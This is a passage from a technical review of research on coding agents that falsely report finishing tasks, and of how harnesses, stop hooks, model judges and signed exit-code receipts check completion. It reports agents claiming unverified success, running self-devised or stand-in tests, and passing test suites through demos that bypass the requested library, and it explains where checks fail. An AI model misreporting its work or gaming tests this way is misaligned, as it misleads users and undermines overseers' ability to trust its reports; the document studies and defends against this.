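OpenAI had earlier attributed false claims by its o3 model to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete runs in Smyth and colleagues' tests were misleading, and 48.4% explicitly claimed a complete review. The problem therefore remained common on this kind of task, but we can't tell whether the training helped without a comparable run of o3.

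### Reports on software work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They checked 435 work reports against the records that preceded them. In 162 reports (37.2%), they found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support.

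That figure counts any unfaithful claim, however small, so it is not a rate of false "done". To see what such claims are about, Yang and colleagues used a different sample of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. Some claims belonged to more than one category:

| Kind of unfaithful claim | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", when the changes had gone to a different branch from the one requested |
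| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items, when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A named component blamed for silent audio, when no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Production reported healthy with the new fix, when the health result belonged to an older version |

Many of these reports accompanied real work. Agents more often inferred a larger result from a smaller real one than invented a success, so "unfaithful" here does not usually mean "fabricated". In the case of the wrong branch, the agent had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result, but to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy. In another case, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a simulated client. The agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next real attempt.

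This sample also gives a rough idea of how much extra work a false pass creates in ordinary software development. Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, with means of 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes. These figures cover only problems that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Unnoticed false claims may have no consequences or much more serious ones.

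On harder tasks, an agent can claim success in every failed run that ends with a report. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and examined in detail the failures of the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The agent failed 45 of them. Ten of those runs ended without a final report, and in all 35 of the others the agent reported that it had verified every specified requirement. It therefore falsely reported success in 78% of failed runs and 56% of all runs. If the 18 successful runs ended with similar reports, about two-thirds of the agent's claims of success were false.

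The agents had usually run checks, but they had devised those checks themselves. In one task, the agent had to design a games console whose video output matched a reference image exactly. It made real repairs that reduced the mismatch considerably. Then it compared frame 40 of the console's output with frame 60 of its own model, found no difference and reported a pixel-perfect result. The hidden test found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. openJiuwen had prompted the agent to check the requirements again before finishing, but the agent spent seven more turns applying the same faulty comparison. In three other failures, the agent saw a discrepancy and attributed it to something other than its solution, such as a defect in its own test. Each time, the hidden test failed on the point the agent had dismissed.

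Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *AgentSWE*, for which they asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. They compared each builder's final report with its own logs, files and test feedback. These records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on newly created agents and 3 of 19 reports on improved ones, or 15% overall. They contradicted no report that admitted partial failure, which fits the pattern in AppWorld.

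Those builders were no more successful than Kimi. Of the 50 agents they created, 20 scored zero on cases that the builders had not seen. Eleven creation runs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A builder could therefore report its results accurately and still deliver an agent that did not do the job. Wang and colleagues checked whether a claim contradicted the evidence the agent had, while Li and colleagues used hidden tests to check whether the work was right. A harness that accepts "done" is exposed to all incorrect work, including errors the agent had no way of detecting.

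False reporting can also be passed on to the agents that builders modify. In another set of tasks, builders had to add features to existing agents, and 33 runs delivered a result. When Wang and colleagues ran the 33 modified agents, 13 misreported their own outcomes.

### Whether a transcript judge can catch a false report

If the agent's closing message is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to have a model judge the transcript. Advani tested five models as judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on a sample of about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, which Advani converted into a suspicion score.

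The measure of accuracy was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would score 0.5.

The judges' best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Checklists and instructions to go through the run turn by turn did not help, nor did giving three of the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions.

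Advani argues that judges take confident language as evidence of success. When he compared false successes with honest failures, the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30. Both groups had failed, so a judge that followed the outcome should have scored near 0.5, but the judges consistently rated agents that admitted failure as more suspect. Confident closing messages cannot be the whole explanation, because removing them raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. Confident language earlier in the transcript may have had the same effect, or the judges may have been poor at working out the final state from a list of actions.

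A much simpler method did better on the same question. Advani counted the words and word pairs in each closing message, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and trained standard statistical classifiers to separate false successes from real ones. On tasks absent from the training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of false successes, and half of the flags were false alarms. A gate that blocked the flagged runs would have a false-pass rate α of about 0.28 and a false-block rate β of about 0.05.

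The paper compares that 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision and recall figures imply that nearly half of the runs in the judge's sample were false successes, against 7% in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its sample could have caught little more than a fifth of them. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of false successes, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence.

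The classifier scored only about 0.69 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the reverse, although 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain recovered most of the loss. On tau2-bench, those labels depended on a check of the final database. A harness without such a check has no reliable examples for training the classifier.

Every run in Advani's AppWorld comparison had failed. Advani reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a classifier that used the sequence of the agent's calls to the apps, and at most 0.54 for the judges. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" each time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. The classifier learned to distinguish failed runs in which the agent wrote "success" from those in which it wrote "fail", which a harness can read directly from the status field. The 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can catch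 false reports among real successes.

Other studies have found judges more accurate, but most measured something else:

- *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that its researchers agreed with a judge's final verdict in 43 of 50 runs.
- In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge working through detailed criteria matched human decisions 96% of the time, across 941 decisions on 50 tasks.
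- In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, a judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions matched the human verdict on 95 of 120 tasks. A program that inspected the state of the application matched it on 113.

A judge can have high agreement and a low AUROC. On tau2-bench, a judge that accepted every "done" would be right about 93% of the time but would catch no false successes. *OpenComputer* has the most informative comparison, because the judge and the state check assessed the same finished runs. The judge disagreed with the humans 25 times, while the check disagreed with them 7 times, though the researchers had written the check for these tasks.

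Yang and colleagues obtained the strongest result for reading transcripts. Their detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, splits a report into separate claims and checks the earlier record for support for each one, using the categories of error the team had found. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Advani's judges were older models given a broader question, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the method.

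Checking claims against a record is also narrower than establishing the result. The detector can flag that a test used a simulated client, but it can't find a fault that left no trace in the transcript. It was also sometimes too strict. In one case it rejected the claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. A harness that inspected the folder could have settled the question without a judge.

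### The effect of changing the policy

In recorded runs, the agent's own decision to stop was final. If the final state was saved, researchers can run a check on it afterwards and estimate α and β for that first proposal to finish. They can't observe what the agent would have done after a refusal.

In the tau2-bench runs, a perfect gate would have refused all 616 false successes. If every one of those agents had then corrected its work, the share of successful runs would have risen from 82% to 89%. If none had, the share would have stayed at 82%, and the 616 runs would have ended as unverified after extra attempts, instead of as false passes. Li and colleagues' console task gives a reason not to assume the higher figure, since another round of checking changed nothing there, although the agent received only a reminder and no specific fault to correct.

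A new policy may also change behaviour before it first rejects a claim of success. An agent that knows about a check may test its work more carefully, or it may try to pass the check instead of doing the task. Researchers can measure these effects only by running the same tasks under different policies, as Orzechowski and colleagues did with policies that included self-report.

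## How harnesses in use decide that an agent is finished

Widely used coding harnesses let users attach a check that runs when the agent proposes to finish. Without one, the harness accepts the agent's decision to stop.

### The default in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ends a run when the model responds without calling a tool. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model edits a login module, reruns the tests and writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The harness then labels the result "success". Anthropic tells developers to read this label to find out whether the task succeeded or the run hit a limit. But the label depends only on how the run ended, so an agent that stops early and reports a repair it never made also gets "success".

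A developer can cap a run's turns or its cost in dollars, though both limits are off by default. A run that reaches either cap returns an error label. Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in production. Strands Agents also has separate stop reasons for a run that uses up its turns or tokens. These labels keep an interrupted run from looking like a completed one, although the agent may have finished the job just before it reached the limit.

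### Stop hooks

A user can replace the default with a *stop hook*, typically a script that Claude Code runs each time the model finishes responding. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the script receives the model's last message, the location of the transcript and a list of background tasks. It can also read files, run tests or query a database, so a stop hook can enforce an exit-code receipt or a desired-state check. For the backup, it might look like this:

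```
#!/bin/bash
if ! ./test-restore.sh backup.gz; then
    echo "Test restore failed. Details are in restore.log." >&2
    exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

Here `test-restore.sh` is the company's own script for the test restore. If the script fails, the hook returns 2, which refuses the stop, and Claude Code passes the error message to the model as the reason to continue. If the hook returns 0, the turn ends.

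A test command such as `npm test` typically returns 1 when a test fails, but Anthropic's guide to hooks explains that, on most events, a code other than 0 or 2 does not block the action. A user who registers `npm test` itself as the stop hook therefore lets the agent stop whether the tests pass or fail. To keep the agent from stopping when a test fails, the hook has to convert the 1 into a 2, as Anthropic's examples do.

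Under the same rule, a broken check counts as a pass, so the agent is allowed to stop if the script crashes or a web service that performs the check is down. A user can change this with a setting that makes a failed hook block the action. Neither option allows for an undetermined verdict, but the script's author can reduce the need for one by having the script wait and repeat the check before it returns. Claude Code gives the script ten minutes by default.

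A refusal can also be lost without an error. Instead of returning 2, a hook can refuse by returning 0 and printing a structured message containing the decision "block". If the shell's start-up file prints a greeting first, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the decision. A working hook usually leaves no message in the transcript when it accepts good work either, so a user who looks only at successful runs can't tell a working hook from a broken one.

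Stop hooks can also cause false blocks, because they run after every response, not only when the agent claims to be finished. If the agent stops to ask which database to back up, the hook above prevents it from waiting for the answer. The hook's author has to handle such cases, for example by having the script read the last message. The list of background tasks helps when the agent has paused for a long export to finish. The agent can also stop without passing the hook's check. A stop hook does not run when the user interrupts the agent, and after an API error Claude Code runs a different kind of hook that can't keep the agent working.

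Before version 2.1.147, a hook that repeatedly blocked Claude Code from stopping could keep it running forever. Now, after eight continuations in a row, the harness overrides the next block and ends the turn with a warning. But the count resets whenever the model calls a tool, so the cap only stops an agent that responds to the blocks without using tools. An agent that edits a file after each block can continue indefinitely. Each extra attempt at an impossible task adds to the risk of a false pass, so an unattended agent also needs a turn or cost limit.

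Anthropic's sample script can also end the loop itself. Claude Code passes the hook a value that shows whether an earlier refusal has already kept the agent working, and if it has, the script lets the agent stop. This prevents endless refusals, but the agent's second attempt to finish goes unchecked. With the lenient gate from the earlier worked example (p = 0.6, α = 0.10, β = 0.05), 19.6% of runs would end in a false pass. If the script also checked the second attempt, and reported the run as unverified if that attempt failed the check, false passes would fall to 5.6% and 15.2% of runs would end unverified.

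Claude Code can run hooks at other points, such as when an agent marks a task as completed. Anthropic's sample hook for that event runs the project's tests and keeps the task open if they fail. Another sample, for a member of an agent team that is about to go idle, checks only that the file `dist/output.js` exists, so a file left over from an earlier build would pass.

### Hooks that use a model

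Some conditions are hard to put into a script, so Claude Code can also ask a model. In a *prompt hook*, the model answers in a single call, using only what the harness sends it. In an *agent hook*, a second agent can read files and run commands for up to 50 turns before answering. Anthropic recommends agent hooks for decisions that depend on the state of the code, but classes them as experimental and advises users to prefer scripts in production.

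The `/goal` command sets up a prompt hook for one session. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in `test/auth` pass", and the agent starts work. After each turn, a small model (by default one of Anthropic's Haiku models) reads the condition and the conversation, then returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a short reason. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* points out that a fresh model therefore decides whether the work is complete, instead of the model doing it. But the fresh model can't run commands or open files, so its evidence consists largely of the agent's prose and the output of commands that the agent chose to run.

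Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate. A good condition specifies one measurable result, how to prove it and anything that must not change. For the backup, "the export command has succeeded" would be a poor condition, because the exit code of 0 in the transcript would already satisfy it. "A test restore prints yesterday's last order" would make the agent produce better evidence. A specific condition also gives the evaluator a narrower question than the one Advani put to judges. This may help, but Anthropic gives no error rates.

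After a "not yet met" verdict, the agent continues with the reason as guidance. An "impossible" verdict ends the goal and records it as failed. This stops the agent from retrying when no retry can help, but if the verdict is mistaken, the agent abandons a task it could have completed.

The user can limit the run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The same evaluator judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached the limit. After 20 turns, the whole condition is true even if the tests still fail. If the evaluator then returns "met", Claude Code records the goal as achieved, and only the evaluator's reason shows that the run ended unverified.

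Claude Code also stops the loop if the agent replies for several turns in a row without using a tool, and returns control to the user with the goal still open. If the credit balance runs out, or another error occurs that the user has to fix, it clears the goal with a warning. It postpones evaluation while a subagent or background command is running, to avoid judging unfinished work.

### Codex and Microsoft's Agent Framework

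OpenAI's Codex has a similar system. OpenAI's *Hooks* lists end-of-turn validation among the uses of hooks. A user or administrator writes the script, and Codex runs it with a default time limit of ten minutes. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Hooks After GA*, a stop hook can make the agent continue by returning "block" with a reason. Codex also indicates to the script whether an earlier block has already made the agent continue. An early version of Codex ignored a second block in the same turn, but a later revision removed that guard, so the script's author should limit the number of blocks.

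In May 2026, Codex ran only script hooks. It accepted settings for prompt and agent hooks but skipped those hooks, so a model-based gate moved over from Claude Code would not have run.

Codex also skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed and trusted it. This makes it harder for a project to add a hook without the user's knowledge, but editing a check also switches it off until someone approves the new version. Codex prints a warning at startup, which may go unread if the run is unattended. Administrators can instead install managed hooks, which Codex trusts automatically and users can't turn off from its hook menu.

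Microsoft's Agent Framework builds retries into its harness, where evaluators determine whether to invoke the agent again, within a set limit.

| Mechanism | Who writes the check | Who or what runs it | After a refusal | What limits the retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | Nobody | Nothing; the agent decides to stop | The harness never refuses | Optional turn and cost limits |
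| Claude Code, stop hook with a script | User or administrator | The harness | The agent continues, with the reason | Eight continuations in a row without a tool call |
| Claude Code, `/goal` | User, in ordinary language | A small model that reads the conversation | The agent continues, with the reason | Several turns without a tool call, or a limit in the condition |
| Codex, stop hook | User or administrator | The harness | The agent continues, with the reason | A rule in the script |

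### Reports from makers and operators

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, reported that its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5% after several changes to the harness. One change required the agent to make a verification pass before finishing. Because the 13.7-point rise reflects all the changes together, it doesn't show whether the verification pass raised the score, lowered it or had no effect.

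To isolate the effect of a completion step, researchers need to compare runs that differ only in that step, as some later experiments with completion prompts on coding benchmarks do. Reports such as LangChain's lack this comparison. Companies also choose what to report, and one whose verification step made no difference has less reason to write about it. Even in a controlled comparison, a benchmark score doesn't measure how often the agent falsely reported success or redid finished work.

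*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which agents can only propose that a job is complete. A separate verifier, which can read the work but not change it, decides whether to accept the claim. It refuses if the evidence is weak, a check was skipped, information is outdated or an owner is missing. If a worker reports that a job is partly done, the program that coordinates the agents can't change this to a claim that the job is complete. The system records each decision for later inspection.

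Of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) ended in success. Nguyen and Tran state that this is neither a task-completion rate nor a measure of reliability. The rate could be this high because nearly all the work was right or because the verifier hardly ever refused anything, and a gate that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The data are also insufficient to calculate what share of tasks went through the verifier. Almost 98% of the records came from a single source, and only 17 events came from production use. Nguyen and Tran therefore claim that the gate makes decisions easier to audit, but not that it improves performance.

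Nguyen and Tran ran a second checker alongside the system without letting it block anything. None of the 1,526 cases it marked as safe was a false success, but only 2 of its 518 recommendations to block were correct. Acting on those recommendations would have falsely blocked the other 516 cases, and Nguyen and Tran kept the checker advisory.

Jarmak's monograph gives operating advice for coding agents, drawing on 164 scholarly works, 100 practitioner records and cases from her own systems. She says the strength of the evidence varies by topic, and she presents her suggested starting values as personal defaults, not measured effects. Some of the advice follows from how gates work and doesn't depend on a measured benefit. For example, she ties each verdict to one version of the work, the verifier and the environment, so corrected work needs a new verdict. With `/goal`, the passing test that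 the evaluator reads may predate the agent's last edit, so a user might require the agent to rerun the tests after its final change.

Jarmak also distinguishes a verifier that did not run properly on the right work from one that ran but can't tell good work from bad. The lost refusals in Claude Code are an example of the first fault, and the leftover build file is an example of the second. She recommends testing a gate by deliberately introducing a failure. For the backup hook, an operator could replace `backup.gz` with a truncated copy, then check that the harness sends the agent back to work when it proposes to finish.

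## What an exit-code receipt proves and what it does not

A stop hook can run the tests when the agent proposes to finish, but often the agent has already run them and the harness relies on a receipt from that run. The harness then has to check not only that the exit code was 0, but also what ran, on which version of the files, and whether anything has changed since.

### The fields of a usable receipt

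Suppose a company asks an agent to fix its billing program so that a large discount can't make an invoice total negative. The agent edits `invoice.py` and runs some tests, and the harness records this:

```
command:        pytest tests/test_invoice.py
directory:      /work/billing
commit:         8c41f7e
files_digest:   sha256:5b0e19...
started:        2026-10-07T14:02:11Z
ended:          2026-10-07T14:02:19Z
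exit_code:      0
tests_run:      37
tests_skipped:  2
recorded_by:    harness
```

A *commit* is a saved version of the project in Git, a version-control system. A *digest* is a fingerprint computed from the contents of files, so any change to the files changes the digest.

| Field | Why the harness needs it |
|---|---|
| Command, with all options | `pytest tests/test_invoice.py` runs the tests in one file and `pytest` runs them all, so "the tests passed" could mean either |
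| Directory | The same command in another copy of the project tests that copy |
| Commit and digest | The commit identifies the last saved version, and the digest also covers edits the agent has made since then |
| Start and end time | They show whether the run came before or after the agent's last edit, and a long test suite that finishes instantly probably didn't run |
| Exit code | It is the program's own verdict |
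| Tests run and skipped | pytest returns 0 even if it skips every test |
| Recorder | A number that the agent typed into a file is another self-report |

Having the harness write the receipt protects the record but not the tests, which the agent may have weakened before running them. A more thorough receipt therefore also includes a separate digest of the test files.

### When a receipt goes stale

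The receipt above describes the files as they stood at 14:02. If the agent edits `invoice.py` again at 14:05, the result no longer applies, however small the edit. The harness can detect this by recomputing the digest when the agent proposes to finish and comparing it with the one in the receipt. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) applied this rule to repairs by coding agents. A repair counted as complete only if two named tests each had a pass recorded against the final version of the source code. A missing or undetermined result did not count as a pass.

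The digest has to cover the right files. Test runs often write logs and temporary files, and if the digest includes them, every receipt goes stale immediately and the gate blocks all finished work. If the digest covers only source code, a receipt can remain valid after a change that could affect the test result, such as a new version of a library or different data in a test database.

The simplest response to a stale receipt is to run everything again. That takes eight seconds here, but some test suites take hours, and correcting a spelling mistake in the manual can't affect the invoice tests. A harness can save time if it tracks what each receipt depends on.

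In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) tested MATRIX, a program that records which rules and facts each piece of work relied on. In a simulated case, an agent had finished six tasks needed to approve a new supplier when a privacy rule changed. MATRIX followed the recorded dependencies and reopened only the task concerning the data-processing agreement. A comparison workflow without these records repeated all six. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the comparison workflow repeated 18, and both ended up to date. Salas wrote the case and supplied the dependencies, so the test doesn't show how often real records would be complete. If a dependency is missing from the records, a stale receipt stays in force, and repeating every task is safer.

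### Three inferences from an exit code of 0

People can conclude from an exit code of 0 that the command ran, that the command's own check passed, and that the agent has met the user's request. Ordinary accidents can make any of these conclusions wrong.

A test command can finish without running a test. Test runners look for tests by name or location, and may find none if somebody has moved the test folder. pytest then returns exit code 5, but some other runners return 0. Gao examined a helper script from Superpowers, a public collection of skills for coding agents. When npm, the program that should have started the tests, was missing, the script could finish with "all tests clean" although no test had started. A gate can catch this by rejecting a receipt that shows no tests run, or many fewer than last time.

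A tool may also reprint an old result. Go's test command does this to save time when it detects no relevant change, and it marks the line "(cached)". This is usually sound, but the tool can't detect every change, such as one in a remote database the tests depend on, so the old pass may no longer hold. The harness can turn off the cache for the run it uses to decide whether to accept the work.

The agent may also run the tests on the wrong branch (a branch is a separate line of versions within a project). If it fixes the bug on one branch and tests another, the receipt is accurate but describes code that the user won't receive. The gate therefore has to compare the digest in the receipt with the digest of the version the agent is about to deliver.

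Even when the right command runs on the right code, the exit code may not reflect the result of the check. The backup pipeline returned the exit code of the compression, not the export. A script line that ends in `|| true` returns 0 whatever happens before it. Gao also tested a known defect in Catch2, a test framework for C++. A test program that hit an unexpected error correctly returned 1, but it returned 0 when run with an option that also reports successful checks. A corrected version returned 1 either way. The option changed the exit code in the defective version, so the receipt has to include the command's options.

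The last inference, from a passing test to a satisfied user, fails most easily. Suppose all 37 invoice tests use discounts of 50% or less. They pass after the fix, but they also passed before it, so they are not evidence that the bug is gone. They are still evidence that the agent hasn't broken the behaviour they cover.

The harness can tell which kind of evidence it has by running the same tests on the old code, where a test of the bug should fail. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, gave agents the result of this replay. They found that it reduced the share of runs that ended on inadequate evidence by 7.8 percentage points, compared with a reminder designed to take up the same amount of attention. They detected no drop in repair success.

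An agent's own test can pass without running the real code. Gao searched 2,283 published repair attempts for scripts that tested a stand-in for the real code and confirmed five cases. All five scripts also passed on the unrepaired code, while checks of the real behaviour rejected all five repairs. In two cases, the agent submitted its work after its script passed.

### A test that fails before the repair and passes after it

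Replaying the test on old code would not have caught one of Gao's cases, which involved the web framework Django. Programs often hold back printed text and send it in batches, and calling `flush` sends it immediately. Django wraps the output stream in its own object, and in the faulty version, calling `flush` on the wrapper did not flush the underlying stream. The test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text, and then checked whether the underlying stream had been flushed at any point.

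Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model, made every write flush the stream but didn't fix the explicit `flush` call, which still had no effect. The test went from failing to passing, as it did with the official repair, because the flushes from the writes satisfied it. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called `flush` alone, no flush reached the stream. The patch also caused an error with outputs that accept text but have no flush operation, which had worked before. Another small model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the explicit call and passed both further tests.

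When Gao removed the explicit `flush` call, the correct repairs still passed, apparently because Python also flushes a stream when it discards it. A gate that required a test to fail whenever the call it tests is removed would therefore have rejected correct repairs. Gao's better test checks for a flush during the call itself, before any clean-up can produce one.

This case comes from 118 repair attempts by the two models on 31 tasks, divided into nine groups with different instructions and limits. Of these attempts, 33 ended with an accepted edit, a claim to have finished and valid passes on both named tests. These figures don't estimate how often agents succeed, because Gao chose tasks suited to studying how tests can mislead.

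Some of the 33 repairs were wrong. In two groups that used the same three tasks, receipts supported four completions, all with the same patch to how pytest retrieves warnings. That patch failed existing tests other than the two named ones. In another group, a repair to Django's sorting passed every requested test but put related records in the wrong order, and it failed other existing tests. Running a project's wider test suite is therefore a sensible defence, although the flush patch passed all the additional official tests Gao had selected.

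An agent can also break the test runner that checks its work. In one attempt, Devstral used an undefined name in a Django function that the runner needed to start. Neither requested set of tests reached its target tests, yet the agent claimed a fix. Gao restored the original function during start-up only, and the target tests then ran and failed. When a broken runner keeps the target tests from running, a receipt should record the result as undetermined, not as a failed test. Rechecking later would not help. Under Bhardwaj and colleagues' ownership rule, the gate should return the work to the agent because its edit caused the problem.

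### Correct verdicts with incorrect facts

Some harnesses use a language model to read the receipts, which adds another source of error. Gao measured this error in two experiments with stored receipts.

The first used 25 checks from 13 tasks. Gao made 25 model calls to report on the checks and 400 to interpret the evidence, using two models and four combinations of scope and rules. In one combination, Qwen3 got the facts right in 40 of 50 answers but the verdict right in only 32. In the other eight answers with correct facts, it wrongly declined to decide. A gate that treated those eight answers as refusals would have discarded evidence it already had.

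In the second experiment, two models received complete or missing receipts for 16 checks, with or without a description of the bug, producing 128 answers. A usable verdict appeared in 122 answers, and all of those verdicts were correct. However, 16 answers misreported facts about the check, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the evidence allowed, which left 95 that were sound in both respects.

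Getting all 122 answers correct is an excellent result for a gate that uses only the verdict. But if the harness stores the model's explanation as the record, more than one in five of those records will contain an error. The harness should therefore copy the command, exit code and counts directly from the process.

Salas found a similar gap in a different kind of task, choosing an action based on company policies. One system chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in 6 of them it cited policies that did not apply. A reviewer who checked only the action would have missed the incorrect citations.

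Gao's archive of experimental records is not yet public, so other researchers can't check how the answers were scored.

### Full marks without the requested library

In the flush case, one test had a gap. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a Microsoft study, showed that agents can pass even a large, accurate set of tests without delivering what the user requested.

The task was to rebuild an interactive table, written with the web framework React, as a library (code that other programs can reuse) for another framework, Angular. The instructions explicitly asked for reusable parts. GitHub's Copilot agent attempted it 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5.

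The researchers used 222 tests to compare the new table's behaviour with the original's. A table's behaviour is visible only when a page displays it, so the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library. In a third of the runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the others, it could run them and see their names and results, but not their code. Half of those runs included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The other half had no such warning and less guidance on how to work.

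Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library or its own version for each of four features: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table by keyboard.

| Model and access to tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no access | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude, access with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
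| Claude, access without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT, no access | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT, access with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT, access without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. All 11 runs that used the tests scored at least 221, but in seven of them the demo bypassed the library for at least one feature. Sometimes the library had its own unused version of the feature, and in other cases it had no working version. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, but its closing report still listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished components.

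To confirm their reading of the code, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with functions that did nothing. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library had played no part in the result. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Every field in an exit-code receipt for these runs could have been accurate. The tests ran on the final files and passed, but they covered the demo, and the user had asked for a library. A desired-state check of only the demo's behaviour would have had the same flaw.

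Withholding the tests would not solve the problem. The six runs without access produced real libraries, but each lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. Four Claude runs with access got a full score and also built a library that the demo used. Running the tests through a demo that belongs to the harness and has to call the library would be better. The researchers did something close to this when they scored the runs without access, which had produced no demos. Another useful check is to disable the library and confirm that the tests fail.

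Even a check like this would not cover everything the user might want. Claude's three runs without access each included 10 or 11 test files the agent wrote and the file needed to publish the library as a package. None of its six runs with access included either. The study covers one task and two models, with three runs per condition, so it can't establish how common these results are.

### When a non-zero code blocks finished work

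Exit codes can also lead a harness to reject good work. *When Exit Codes Lie* (Bob, 2026), a blog post about a system of autonomous coding agents, describes a Codex session that committed two fixes and pushed them to the shared repository. The Codex program then returned 126, a code for a command that could not be executed, and the monitoring system recorded the session as a failure. The post attributes the code to an error in the harness, which can fail while shutting down after the work has been pushed.

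The exit code showed how the harness process ended, not whether the task was done. The mistake also affected later work. The system chooses combinations of harness and model by their past results, so each false failure made it less likely to choose a productive combination again.

The system now records a success if a session has made at least one new commit and has not timed out, and it keeps the original exit code in a separate field. This fixes the reported case, but a commit proves only that the agent saved something. If an agent commits a broken fix and the harness then crashes, the new rule produces a false pass. The rule also still blocks a session that finishes its work and then times out. A safer gate would keep the harness's exit code as information about the harness, then check for a valid test receipt for the commit that the agent pushed.

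Requiring more evidence can also cause false blocks. In Salas's supplier case, a comparison agent reviewed its own plan and declared the work complete in all three runs, although the evidence for the data-processing agreement was missing. MATRIX returned the work each time. In a second version of the case, MATRIX requested the missing evidence and accepted the work once a countersigned agreement arrived. Salas had built the gap into the case, so these runs show that the mechanism works but not how often it is needed.

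Salas then tested a rule that required complete paperwork. The test used 30 new sets of documents, which separate AI agents had prepared and reviewed. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete sets, but it also blocked all seven that the reviewers considered complete. Similar rules had blocked none of the 12 complete cases that Salas had written. After repairs, the rule still blocked 17 of the 20 complete sets in a further test of 40.

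A gate that requires at least one test to have run can also cause false blocks. It will stop an agent that has correctly updated a manual and had nothing to test.

### What a signature adds

A harness can sign its receipts with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the receipt and that nobody has altered it since. In August 2026, several people published formats for signed receipts as drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The drafts are individual proposals, not IETF standards.

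*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) notes that a receipt can be valid even if the agent made a mistake or relied on false inputs, or if the action failed to take effect. Even the status "EXECUTED" means only that the system sent or attempted the action. Similarly, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) explains that a receipt recording "allow" shows that a policy permitted an action, not that the action took place. A signature on the invoice receipt would be just as valid if none of the 37 tests covered the bug.

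If the agent can use the signing key, the receipt is a signed self-report. Farley's draft treats evidence as independent only if another party signed it with a key outside the receipt issuer's control. The reader must also get the matching public key from a source other than the receipt.

All three drafts link receipts into a chain, much as Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness links its log entries. Sahu (2026), *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, uses the chain partly to reveal deleted or reordered receipts. But removing the latest receipts leaves a shorter chain that still appears valid, and Farley points out that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most want to hide. The defence, as with the log, is to keep the last digest somewhere else, in this case in a signed record that also gives the chain's length.

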